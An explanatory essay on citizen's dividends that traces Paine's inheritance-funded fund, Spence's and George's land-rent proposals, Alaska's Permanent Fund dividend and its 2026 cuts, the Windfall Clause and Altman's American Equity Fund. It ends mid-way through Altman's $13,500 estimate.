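# The Citizen's Dividend, from Paine's Agrarian Justice to AI Dividend Proposals

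## Paine's national fund and Henry George's land tax

A citizen's dividend is an equal payment to every member of a community, owed as a share of wealth that the members own or created in common. The oldest example of such wealth is land, which nobody made. Some people draw an income from owning it, and advocates of a dividend want some or all of that income to go to everyone. Thomas Paine budgeted an early plan in full in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), and the American journalist Henry George made the best-known economic case for taxing land in 1879. Alaska has since applied the idea to oil, with a yearly payment to its residents, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew on George in a 2021 plan that applied it to technology companies.

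Economists call this income economic rent, meaning income from owning something scarce, beyond what it took to bring that thing into use. Much of what a tenant pays for a house covers the cost of building it, but the land under it was already there. If two identical shops cost the same to build, one on a busy corner and the other on a country road, the extra that a tenant pays for the corner is economic rent.

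A citizen's dividend overlaps with a universal basic income but differs in how it is funded. Earthsharing Devon's *Agrarian Justice* (2020), a modern edition of Paine's pamphlet, defines a basic income as an unconditional income for everybody, with no means test and no regard to work, wealth or family. Under that definition, a government could fund a basic income from any source. A dividend has to come from a particular source, so if that source yields little, the dividend is small, however much people need.

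Welfare differs from both proposals because it goes to people who can show need and stops when the need does, whereas a part-owner does not have to show need. Paine described his plan as "not charity but a right, not bounty but justice". He wanted rich and poor alike to receive the payments, partly to avoid "invidious distinctions" and partly because each person would be collecting something they already owned.

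### Paine's two arguments

Paine was born in England, wrote for the American Revolution and then sat in the French legislature. He addressed *Agrarian Justice* to that legislature's successors. He drafted the pamphlet in the winter of 1795–96 and held it back until the Bishop of Llandaff's sermon on God's wisdom in making both rich and poor provoked him to publish it.

Paine first argues that before farming, land was the common property of the human race, and every person was a joint owner from birth. People had a right to occupy land but no right to own any of it permanently; "neither did the Creator of the earth open a land-office" to issue the first title deeds. Private ownership began with cultivation. A farmer who clears and ploughs a field has a fair claim to the improvement, but the improvement can't be separated from the soil, so over time the farmer's claim extended to the soil too.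 Paine therefore argues that the owner should keep the value of the improvement but owes the community a "ground-rent" for the land beneath it.

Paine also set a test for civilisation as a whole: nobody born after it began should be worse off than they would have been before it. He thought Europe failed this test because millions of its people were worse off than the Indians of North America, who in his account had neither Europe's riches nor its destitution. Returning to hunting was impossible because hunters need about ten times as much land per head as farmers, so most of the population would starve. Paine proposed compensation rather than breaking up estates and handing out plots, which his contemporaries called "agrarian law", because redistribution would rob cultivators of improvements they had made or paid for.

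This argument applies only to land, but Paine wanted to tax every kind of property. He argues that personal property is also taxable because it is "the effect of society". A man living alone could not become rich, even if he owned an island or a continent. In Paine's view, people accumulate more than their own hands produce only because they live among others, so they should pay part of it back. Paine also suspected that many fortunes came from paying workers too little. Since nobody could calculate exactly how much each worker had lost, he proposed that society hold the money for all of them in a common fund.

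### The budget

Paine's fund would pay £15 to every person at twenty-one, and £10 a year for life to everyone from the age of fifty. He proposed to raise the money by taxing property when its owner died, so present owners would lose nothing during their lives. He insisted that they had done nothing wrong, since the fault lay in the system.

Paine took Prime Minister William Pitt's estimate of England's national capital, £1,300 million, and assumed that adults live about thirty years past twenty-one. On average, then, the whole capital would change hands through death once every thirty years, or £43.33 million a year. About £30 million of that would go to sons and daughters, who would pay a tenth. The other £13.33 million would go to more distant relatives and strangers, who would pay roughly another tenth on top of the first, because Paine reasoned that society's claim grew relatively stronger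 as the family tie weakened. The second tenth was an average that included estates with no heir.

| Paine's yearly account for England | |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent of £30,000,000 | £3,000,000 |
| 20 per cent of £13,333,333 | £2,666,666 |
| **Income** | **£5,666,666** |
| £10 each to 400,000 people over fifty | £4,000,000 |
| £15 each to 90,000 people aged twenty-one | £1,350,000 |
| **Left for blind and lame people under fifty** | **£316,666** |

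The income comes to 0.44 per cent of national capital a year. Spread evenly over Paine's population of 7.5 million, it would have given each person about fifteen shillings, which may be why he concentrated it at two points in life. At twenty-one, £15 would help a young couple buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres, and he thought it cheaper to prevent poverty this way than to relieve it. He also expected most families with any property to gain from the plan. An estate of £500 would owe £50, but two children under age would get £30 of that back at twenty-one, and each could expect a pension later.

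An heir would sign a bond for the tenth and pay it off in four quarterly instalments. A national bank would issue notes against the bonds so that payments could begin at once. Despite its name, the national fund would hold no investments and would pay out each year roughly what came in.

Paine's sums only just balance. He admitted that ill health had kept him from studying life expectancy properly, and the surplus would cover fewer than 32,000 extra pensioners, so if he had undercounted people over fifty by 8 per cent, nothing would remain for the disabled. He also assumed that one in ten young people would decline the grant, but the fund would have stayed in surplus even if all 100,000 had taken it.

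### Where the argument is weak

Paine never derives the tenth. He writes only that the natural inheritance in an estate "perhaps" cannot fairly count for less than a tenth and should not count for more. Elsewhere he says that cultivation gave the earth "a tenfold value", which would make raw land worth a tenth as much as farmed land. But he gives no evidence for the tenfold figure, and it could not apply to a merchant's stock or a banker's gold. For such property he has to rely on his second argument, that the whole of a fortune comes from society. That argument sets no rate, so it would support taking half of a fortune as easily as a tenth.

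The tax works like the ground-rent Paine describes. Taking ten per cent of every estate once in thirty years raises as much as a yearly charge of 3.3 per cent on a tenth of the national capital, which is a plausible rent for a common share of that size. It is much more doubtful that the plan meets his other standard, that nobody should be worse off than before civilisation. A destitute labourer of thirty-five would get nothing for another fifteen years. Paine describes the £15 payment as compensation "in part", and he seems to have based the payments on the revenue available rather than on the size of the loss.

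Many libertarians reject Paine's premise that the earth was originally owned in common. They think it was unowned, so the first person to farm a field took it from nobody and owes nobody rent. Paine defends joint ownership largely on the religious ground that God gave the earth to everyone, and a reader who does not share that belief needs another reason to prefer common ownership to none. But the libertarian view does not rule out Paine's argument entirely. Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, allowed people to take unowned things only if this left others no worse off, a condition close to Paine's own test for civilisation. Much of the dispute then depends on the factual question of how badly the landless fare compared with a world in which nobody had claimed land.

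### Spence's reply

Radicals objected that Paine asked for too little. His plan was debated publicly in London on 13 March 1797, according to Radical Translations, a database of revolutionary-era texts. Six days later Thomas Spence, who had campaigned for common ownership of land for more than twenty years, signed the preface to *The Rights of Infants* (1797). He welcomed Paine's principle but called his payments "poor, beggarly stipends".

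Spence objected to Paine's tenth, which he read as a claim that private owners had made the land ten times more valuable and so deserved nine-tenths of it. He replied that labourers had done the ploughing and building. Their families had also bought the food and rented the houses, and without those customers nobody would have farmed the fields or built the towns. If the whole working population left, he argued, the great estates would go back to wilderness.

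Spence's alternative was to give all the rent to the parish. Committees of women would collect the rents of land and houses and let vacant property to the highest bidder on seven-year leases. Spence chose women because he had concluded that the men could not be depended on. The rents would pay for national government, streets, building repairs and local officials, and all other taxes would end. Every quarter, the parish would divide the remainder, which he guessed would be two-thirds of the total, equally among all its inhabitants, including day-old babies. Landowners would lose their land and buildings all at once but keep their movable wealth.

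Spence's plan comes much closer than Paine's to what people now call a basic income, because everyone gets the same amount, regularly, from birth. But his argument against Paine's tenth does not quite justify equal payments. If labourers created the value of the land, it follows more naturally that they should receive it in proportion to their work. Giving every infant an equal share requires the older premise that the earth belongs to all. Spence's plan also takes buildings regardless of who paid for them, an injustice Paine had tried to avoid. Still, *The Real rights of Man*, a scholarly article on the two men and the Chartists, concludes that Spence had a more decisive influence than Paine on later radicals' views about land.

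### George's land tax

George argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that rent explained why poverty persisted while steam, railways and machinery multiplied what a worker could produce. Everyone needs somewhere to work, and the owner of a good site can charge the difference between what it yields and what the same effort would yield on the poorest land in use. As population grows, people have to settle worse land, which widens the difference everywhere else. Growth also gathers people into towns, where trade and specialised work make them more productive, but only on those sites. New inventions also raise the demand for land. Owners who expect prices to keep rising then hold land idle, which makes it scarcer still.

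In *The Crime of Poverty*, an 1885 speech in Burlington, Iowa, George pointed to a hole in the ground beside one of the town's streets. A man who needed somewhere to dump soil had offered $300 for it, but the owner was holding out for $1,000. The owner had done nothing to the hole, while other people had built up the land around it.

Real wages in industrial countries rose several times over in the century after George concluded that wages could not rise as long as land stayed in private hands. But the case for his tax requires only the weaker claim that a plot gains value from what other people do nearby.

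George proposed a tax on the value of land, excluding buildings and other improvements, that would take nearly all the rent. He saw no need to nationalise land: "It is not necessary to confiscate land; it is only necessary to confiscate rent." Owners would keep their titles, could sell or bequeath their plots, and would retain a small percentage of the rent for collecting it. The state would abolish every other tax.

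In the chapter *The Proposition Tried by the Canons of Taxation*, George explains why a land tax would not harm production. When Egypt's ruler Mohammed Ali taxed date trees, farmers cut them down, but a tax twice as large on the land would not have reduced the amount of land. People make less of what is taxed, which raises prices and passes the tax on to buyers, whereas the supply of land is fixed. If a bare lot rents for $100 a year and the state takes $80, the owner cannot raise the rent to $180, because tenants were already paying as much as the site was worth to them and the number of sites has not changed. An owner who leaves the lot empty still owes the $80, so the tax pushes idle land into use. This all depends on whether assessors can value the land separately from what stands on it, which George thought would be easy because land cannot be hidden.

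In the same chapter, George disagrees with Paine's second argument. He argues that the community creates only "the value of land", though he goes on to allow an exception for other natural monopolies. He holds that what people make or save belongs to them in full. He therefore taxes far fewer things than Paine does, but takes almost all of what he does tax, while Paine takes a tenth.

### Cash or public services

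Later followers of George often propose paying out land revenue in cash, but his own writings only partly support this. He wanted the money first to replace all other taxes, so that most people would gain by keeping their whole wages. He expected a growing surplus after that, and in *Of the Changes That Would Be Wrought in Social Organization* he proposes spending it on public baths, museums, libraries, universities, heat and light, without mentioning a payment to each citizen.

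George goes further in the Burlington speech, where he says that the way to share the land is to "divide up the income that comes from the land" and quotes with approval an English friend's slogan, "No taxes and a pension for everybody". By dividing the income he means funding public revenue from land values. The payments he describes are for orphans, people hurt in accidents and those too old to work. He wants them to receive the money as a right, and compares this with public schools, which do not degrade children as charity schools do. But he calls all such benefits "incidental", because he cared most about bringing idle land into use and raising wages. George argued for common ownership of rent and favoured pensions, but his programme did not include an equal cash payment to everyone.

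### The buyer in good faith

The main objection to George is that his tax would hurt people who bought their land honestly. At a 5 per cent return, the lot that rents for $100 sells for about $2,000. An annual tax of $80 would cut its price to about $400, and someone who had spent their savings on it the year before would lose about $1,600. John Stuart Mill agreed that private property in land was unjust in principle, but for this reason he wanted to tax only future increases in value. The philosopher Herbert Spencer thought the claims of honest buyers were among the hardest problems society would have to settle.

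George replies in *Claim of Land Owners to Compensation* that the law already treats such buyers more harshly than he would. If a court finds that a plot belongs to someone else, the innocent buyer loses the land and any house they have built on it, and gets nothing from the true owner. George would let owners keep their buildings. He also argues that the wrong is still going on, because each year's rent is taken from what people produce that year, and past robbery is no reason to accept more of it. Paying owners the market price would leave the public no better off, he argues, because people would then owe more in interest than they now pay in rent, since the price already includes the increases that buyers expect.

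James Arbuckle pointed out in *The Ownership of Land* (1885) that under George's scheme the family that first seized the land could sell it and keep the full price, while the comparatively innocent buyer bore the loss. George's comparison with a faulty title does not help his case much either. A careful buyer can search for a rival claimant, but no search would have revealed a flaw in every title in the country. The government that declared all the titles faulty would also be the one that had registered and enforced them. George's point about compensation is stronger, and it leaves a choice between burdening present owners and burdening everyone else.

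George conceded in 1890 that the tax could come "only by gradual steps". The Georgist site Wealth and Want reproduces this remark beside a later writer's argument that no buyer has a guarantee against changes in tax policy. Introducing the tax slowly would reduce the initial loss to landowners, but land prices would start to fall as soon as buyers believed the later steps were coming. Paine's death duty largely avoids this problem but raises far less money.

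Oser (1974) recounts in *The Public's Reception of Henry George and Progress and Poverty* that conservatives feared a state that took rent without compensation might take factories next, while socialists complained that George left capitalists alone. Pittsburgh and some other American cities came to tax buildings at a lower rate than land, but no government adopted the single tax on a large scale, according to The Globalist's *After Paine*.

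## The Alaska Permanent Fund dividend

The state of Alaska already owned the land at Prudhoe Bay when companies found oil there in 1968, so it didn't have to take land from anyone who had bought it in good faith. The companies lease the land and pay royalties, which are the landlord's share of what they pump. Alaska could thus write into a lease the kind of ground-rent that Paine had to persuade landowners they owed the community. The state saves part of the royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident an equal cash dividend each year. Politicians who want the public to share in AI profits now cite Alaska as a model, though critics object that AI companies are unlike oil.

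### How the fund works

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling leases, and many residents thought the legislature spent it too fast. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25 per cent of the state's mineral royalties, lease payments and bonuses into a permanent fund. The amendment does not cover the taxes that oil companies pay on production, profits and property, so the fund receives much less than a quarter of the state's total oil revenue.

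The fund is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments whose returns can be spent or paid out. A state corporation invests the money around the world. Unlike Paine's national fund, Alaska's keeps its deposits, and the state spends only the earnings, so the dividend can outlast the oil. The first deposit, in February 1977, was $734,000. The corporation reported in *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) that the fund had since returned $114.5 billion, of which $51.4 billion had gone to dividends and state services.

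The constitution forbids the legislature from spending the principal. Realised earnings go into an earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority vote. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026) reported an audited fund total of $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026. About $73.8 billion of that was principal, including gains on investments the fund had not yet sold, and $18.1 billion was in the earnings reserve.

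### Hammond's shareholders

Jay Hammond, the Republican governor from 1974 to 1982, thought of Alaska as a company and its residents as the shareholders. He wanted them to receive some of their resource wealth directly, instead of leaving politicians to spend all of it. He also expected the dividend to protect the fund, because people who got a cheque from it every year would resist attempts to raid it.

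Hammond wanted long-standing residents to hold more shares than newcomers. A 1980 law therefore offered each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, so someone who had lived there since statehood would get $1,050. Ron and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the scale by eight votes to one for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Alaska had argued that the scale would encourage people to stay, give them a reason to want the fund managed prudently, and reward their past contributions. The Court answered that paying people for the years before 1980 could not change their behavior in those years. It also held that a state may not use benefits to reward past residence, because the same reasoning would let it ration schooling or set tax rates by length of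 residence.

The legislature had a fallback law ready, and that year each eligible resident received $1,000. The dividend is equal because of a court ruling, and Hammond's original design was further from Paine's idea that everyone is a joint owner from birth than the equal dividend is. To qualify, residents must have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intend to remain, and a felony sentence during that year disqualifies them. Children receive the same amount as adults.

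### The formula and the 2026 payment

State law contains a formula for the dividend, which the legal publishers FindLaw and Justia reproduce. The state adds up the fund's net income for the last five fiscal years, leaving out gains on investments it has not sold. It takes 21 per cent of the total and assigns half of that to dividends. It then subtracts running costs and earlier obligations, and divides the rest by the number of eligible applicants. Since 21 per cent of five years' income is slightly more than one average year's income, the formula gives residents about half of what the fund earns in a typical year.

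The Legislative Finance Division, the legislature's non-partisan budget staff, estimated in *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* that the formula would pay about $3,700 to each recipient in 2026, or $2,365.9 million in all. The formula distributes half of 21 per cent of the fund's income over five years, so that total implies five-year income of about $22.5 billion. The estimate dates from January, before the fund closed its financial year with a record $8.2 billion of income, so the final formula figure would probably have been higher. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed paying the formula amount in full. The Division's *Transaction Change Detail* records how the legislature reduced it.

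| The 2026 dividend | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's proposal, following the formula | $2,365.9 million | about $3,700 |
| Passed by the House | $992.4 million | about $1,500 |
| Enacted | $674.1 million | $1,000 |

The legislature added a $200 energy relief payment to the $1,000 dividend, for a total of $1,200. Sabbatini, a reporter for the *Juneau Independent*, attributes the extra money to high oil prices during the Iran war. The governor's office expected to pay nearly 600,000 people starting in October, according to its release in Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The number grows over the following months as officials approve late applications.

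### Effects on work and poverty

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu investigated whether the dividend led Alaskans to work less. Because no single state resembles Alaska closely enough for a fair comparison, they combined several states into a weighted average that had matched Alaska before the payments began, and used it to estimate what would have happened without the dividend. Their data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly federal household survey.

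Jones and Marinescu found that the dividend had no detectable effect on total employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, an increase of 17 per cent. They suggest that residents spent their dividends locally and so created jobs, which could have offset any work that others gave up. Their result describes the whole economy, and some individuals may well have cut their hours.

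This method works best when nothing else sets the state apart after the policy begins, which makes it hard to apply to Alaska. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, which may have encouraged people to work, and the oil-price crash of 1986 hit it much harder than most states. The finding is good evidence against a large fall in employment, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, has done the most thorough work on the dividend's effect on poverty. Official surveys miss much of the dividend, partly because they do not ask about young children's income. Berman rebuilt family incomes from household records, then counted the people below the US poverty line with and without the dividend. In *A Rising Tide That Lifts All Boats* (2024), he estimates that the dividend cut the number of poor Alaskans by 20 to 40 per cent. Among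 Indigenous people in rural areas, it lowered the poverty rate from 28 to less than 22 per cent.

Berman's comparison assumes that families would have earned the same amount without the dividend. Jones and Marinescu's result makes that assumption more plausible, at least for the state as a whole. Large families also benefit substantially because every child receives a payment. A couple with three children receives $8,000 when the dividend is $1,600 per person, close to its long-run average after inflation.

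Neither study can show what would happen if the payment were large enough to live on. An extra $1,600 does not allow someone earning $40,000 to quit, so the studies cannot show how many people would quit if they could afford to. A much larger dividend would probably also require new taxes, which might discourage work, while Alaska pays for its dividend out of investment income. The fund is too small to pay a dividend that large. If the state gave residents everything it plans to withdraw in fiscal 2027 and spent none of it on services, each would get about $6,700, less than half the US poverty line for a person living alone.

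### How the dividend lost its guarantee

For more than thirty years the state paid the dividend by formula and funded most services from oil revenue. Oil prices fell by more than half between 2014 and 2017, and the state ran deficits of nearly $3 billion a year. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, so residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The following year the legislature set the payment at $1,100, although the formula would have given more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017).

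Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, challenged the veto together with two Republican former senators. They argued that the formula required the money to go to residents automatically, without an appropriation that a governor could veto. Alaska's constitution generally bars legislators from earmarking revenue in advance, but the 1976 amendment had made an exception for the permanent fund, and the plaintiffs believed it covered the fund's income. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the exception covered only the mineral revenue going into the principal. Dividends therefore need an appropriation every year, as schools and prisons do, and the governor can veto it.

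The ruling left Alaskans, whom Hammond saw as shareholders, with no enforceable claim to a dividend. A company's shareholders usually cannot force it to pay one either, but they can sell their shares, while Alaskans who move away lose their stake and receive nothing for it.

In 2018 the legislature limited the state's withdrawals from the fund. The annual withdrawal is now 5 per cent of the fund's average value over the first five of the last six fiscal years. For fiscal 2027, the Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor’s FY27 Budget* (2026) averages the year-end values from 2021 to 2025 to get $79.9 billion, 5 per cent of which is $4.0 billion. Because the average lags behind a growing fund, that withdrawal is about 4.3 per cent of what the fund held in June 2026.

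Money withdrawn from the Permanent Fund goes to the state's general fund and pays for both dividends and services. In fiscal 2026 it supplied about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators could spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). But legislators never repealed the old dividend formula, which would take nearly 60 per cent of the 2027 withdrawal. Dunleavy proposed the formula payment in his most recent budgets, and the legislature reduced it. The Legislative Finance Division describes the dividend as a "shock absorber" for the budget, since it rises and falls with the price of oil.

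### Dividends or public services

Legislators who favour a smaller dividend base their case on the budget. Dunleavy's proposal for fiscal 2027 would have produced a deficit of $1.54 billion and used nearly half of the state's main savings account to cover it. After paying for everything else in his plan, the state would have had about $826 million left, enough for a dividend of $1,200 to $1,300. The formula dividend would have cost almost as much as the state's general-fund spending on education and health combined. Legislators can also point out that spending on state agencies has already fallen 16.6 per cent since 2015, after inflation.

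Defenders of the formula reply that the money belongs to residents before it belongs to the government. "This is the people's money," one House member told colleagues during the 2026 debate, according to the Juneau Independent. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because joint owners can choose to take their income as schools and roads. But if the money does belong to residents, the government should have to show that they would get more from the services than from the cash.

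A stronger argument for the dividend is that cutting it takes a larger share of income from poorer residents. Reducing the payment from $3,700 to $1,000 costs every eligible resident $2,700, or $10,800 for a family of four. The $2,700 is 13.5 per cent of a $20,000 income but only 1.35 per cent of a $200,000 income. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the full dividend, adds in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (2026) that richer households have other investments to fall back on. Nationally, the highest-earning fifth of households average about $10,200 a year in interest, rent and similar income, while the middle fifth average about $1,300. For many Alaskans, the dividend is most of their investment income.

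Defenders also repeat Hammond's argument that the cheques give people a reason to guard the fund. In 1999, 84 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to let the government spend some of its earnings, even though the governor and many other officials had backed it. But public support did not prevent the 2016 veto, and in 2025 the dividend was the smallest ever after inflation. The constitutional ban on spending the principal has protected the fund better than public opinion has. Public support may still influence legislators, since the payment rose in each of the last three election years, from $1,114 to $3,284 in 2022, from $1,312 to $1,702 in 2024 and from $1,000 to $1,200 in 2026. High oil prices also contributed to the increases in 2022 and 2026.

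Alaska could pay a larger dividend and keep its services if it taxed incomes, as most states do. Richer residents would then bear more of the cost, and so would nonresidents who work in Alaska, who lose nothing when the state cuts the dividend. The objection is that the state would be taxing some residents to send cheques to all of them, including the rich. Alaska has raised very little new revenue since the oil crash. The Legislative Finance Division counts the 2018 withdrawal rule as the only significant measure. In 2025 Dunleavy vetoed a change to corporate taxes that would have raised at most $65 million a year, less than $110 per dividend recipient.

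## The Windfall Clause and Altman's American Equity Fund

Alaska could pay a dividend because it already owned the oil. The public had no such claim on AI companies when two plans for sharing their possible future earnings appeared in 2020 and 2021. Under the Windfall Clause, companies would promise part of any enormous profits to the whole world. Sam Altman proposed that the United States tax large companies and private land and pay the proceeds to its adult citizens through an American Equity Fund.

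### A pledge made in advance

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a contract that binds an AI company to donate part of any windfall profits, meaning profits so large that only an economically transformative advance in AI could produce them. They suggested a rough threshold of 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They found no company in history whose profits had reached that level.

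A company would have to sign the Windfall Clause early, while a windfall is still unlikely and the promise earns some goodwill at little expected cost. Once a windfall looked likely, the company would expect to owe a very large sum and would probably refuse to sign.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue mostly from the harm AI could do, not from public ownership of it. They say AI could leave many people unemployable through no fault of their own and concentrate wealth and political power in a few companies. They add that the public has paid for much of the basic research and for the training of engineers, so it may fairly recover some of that money. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues offer a reason closer to Paine's claim that fortunes come from society: generative AI gets much of its value from training data, which people produced over centuries. Neither this reason nor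 Paine's claim implies a particular rate of payment.

### One company's bill

The clause works like an income tax with brackets set as fractions of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their rates only as an illustration. They apply them to an imaginary company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Donation |
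|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0 | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000 billion** | **$488.12 billion** |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company that earns more always keeps more. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1 per cent rate.

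The hypothetical company gives away just under a tenth of its profit. If ten billion people shared the money equally, each would get about $49 a year. That would help someone in extreme poverty but would not replace anyone's wages. A much larger payment would require higher rates, several such companies or fewer recipients.

### Why directors could agree

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Cullen O'Keefe recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did nothing with it for a while because they doubted that company directors could legally agree to it.

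Directors have a duty to act in the company's interests. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, lets directors give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable. Its courts take some guidance from the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts, which is 10 per cent of taxable income. The $488 billion donation is just inside that limit, but a slightly more profitable company's donation would exceed it.

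O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. But investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, so the grant was probably reasonable at the time.

"The Windfall Clause" estimates the expected cost of signing the clause by supposing that a company in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the expected cost is $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might recruit idealistic researchers more easily and face less risk that a government would seize its assets.

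The estimate depends heavily on when the windfall is expected and how likely it is. By the same method, a company with a 10 per cent chance of owing that bill in ten years would face an expected cost of about $170 billion. The legal defence therefore weakens as the windfall becomes more likely, which gives companies another reason to sign early or not at all. *The Windfall Clause* warns that "the clock is ticking".

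Investors might prefer a rival that has not signed, because it could offer them higher returns. O'Keefe and colleagues say the project may not be worth pursuing if nobody can solve this problem. They suggest that a signatory could donate non-voting shares and sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reports a more hopeful result from a mathematical model of companies racing to build AI. When no company has a clear lead, a well-chosen clause can in theory raise every company's expected payoff and still make the race fully safe. The race becomes safer because a company that must give away part of its winnings has less to gain from neglecting safety.

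### Making the winner pay

A company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it would have hundreds of billions of dollars a year to gain by breaking its promise to share them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest writing the contract under the law of countries with strong courts and making the company pay the other side's legal fees. They also suggest giving the other side access to any AI that helps the company in litigation. But they concede that no contract can guarantee that the rule of law will survive.

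*The Windfall Clause* has better answers on evasion. A company could not hide its profits in a subsidiary if the contract counted the whole group's earnings. It also could not pay everything out to shareholders first, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after it has provided for its debts. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed the clause, the sale price would count as profit, and the donation would come out of that profit. It is harder to see what would stop the leading researchers from leaving to start a new company, since no sale would take place. A company that spent its revenue on research as fast as it came in would also report little profit and owe little.

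Someone would then have to decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a fund run by experts who make grants, a fund that uses AI for the United Nations' development goals, and a Windfall Trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Only the trust resembles a citizen's dividend, and they doubt that cash should be the whole plan. They note that the charity evaluator GiveWell rates malaria prevention as more cost-effective than cash grants.

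Many people would rather have elected governments tax the windfall and decide how to spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes are often more legitimate and easier to enforce, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. But they doubt that governments would agree on one soon, whereas a pledge needs only the company's consent. They also doubt that a national government would spend much of its own tax revenue on foreigners.

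Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* presents the objection that by the time people need the money, whoever controls AI may be too powerful to be forced to pay. This objection applies to both taxes and pledges. If a company signs a pledge early, no one has to win a political fight later, but the pledge still depends on the company obeying the courts.

### What became of the pledge

No major AI company appears to have signed. The forecasting site Metaculus resolved a question by AABoyles (2020), *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* by 2025, as "No" in February 2025. Legal work on the idea also slowed. *England & Wales & Windfalls* came from a project to check the clause against the law of seven common-law jurisdictions, but its writer shelved the project in 2023.

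The Windfall Trust exists but has no windfall money to distribute. It began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from powerful technology, which was turning it into a separate organisation in late 2024. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the plan was to hold assets on behalf of all humanity and pay the poorest people first, so that a minimum income would gradually rise. Payments would be unequal, at least at first, but a small fund would be more useful this way. The Trust has since turned to policy. It publishes a newsletter on the economics of AI and a guide, described in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, for governments that have no plan for large-scale economic disruption. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, one of the Trust's founding researchers, still argues for a global dividend.

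OpenAI had made a similar promise about its own profits. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the caps going to the non-profit that controlled the company. Regulators in California and Delaware later approved an overhaul of OpenAI's governance, according to Goodmans' *Compute Is the New Currency*. That 2025 restructuring replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a shareholding. The non-profit now gains from any rise in OpenAI's value, but it has lost its claim to everything above the caps, which would have been worth most in a windfall.

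A Windfall Clause might have been harder to undo than OpenAI's cap, because it would be a contract with an outside organisation that could refuse to give it up. The cap benefited OpenAI's own non-profit, which could agree to drop it. Still, outsiders may struggle to hold a company to its original purpose. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued to make it a non-profit again, but a jury found that he had brought his claims too late, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues rely on similar time limits to protect an old pledge from shareholder lawsuits.

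### Altman's tax on companies and land

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposes a compulsory scheme. He predicts that AI will do more and more of the work people are now paid to do, shifting income from workers to owners, so he wants governments to tax what people own instead of what they earn. Every year, companies above a certain size would give 2.5 per cent of their market value to an American Equity Fund, and private landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. The fund would pay every citizen over 18 an equal amount.

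Landowners would pay in cash, but companies would pay in their own shares. Altman prefers this equity tax to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them abroad, while all shareholders want the share price to rise.

Altman follows George in arguing for a tax on land because the community creates its value, but he argues for a tax on companies mainly because capitalism will not last unless most people own part of what it produces. This second argument is a reason for the government to share company wealth, but it does not show that citizens already own any of it.

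Altman expects land to be hard to value, and suggests either federal assessors or local ones whose figures the government would check against actual sales. Companies might move abroad to escape the tax, so he would base it on the share of their revenue that came from America. Large private companies could let the tax accrue until they went public, or pay in cash if they stayed private for a long time. He would also forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments.

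Altman worries that citizens would keep voting themselves more money, and wants a constitutional amendment to set the range of allowable tax rates. In Alaska, legislators instead cut the dividend to pay for services. An amendment that limited only the top rate would not have prevented that cut.

### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman estimates that each adult would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. He starts with $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of private land, and assumes that both double in ten years. He then takes off 15 per cent because the tax would make these assets less attractive to own:

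($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 2.5 per cent = $3.4 trillion a year

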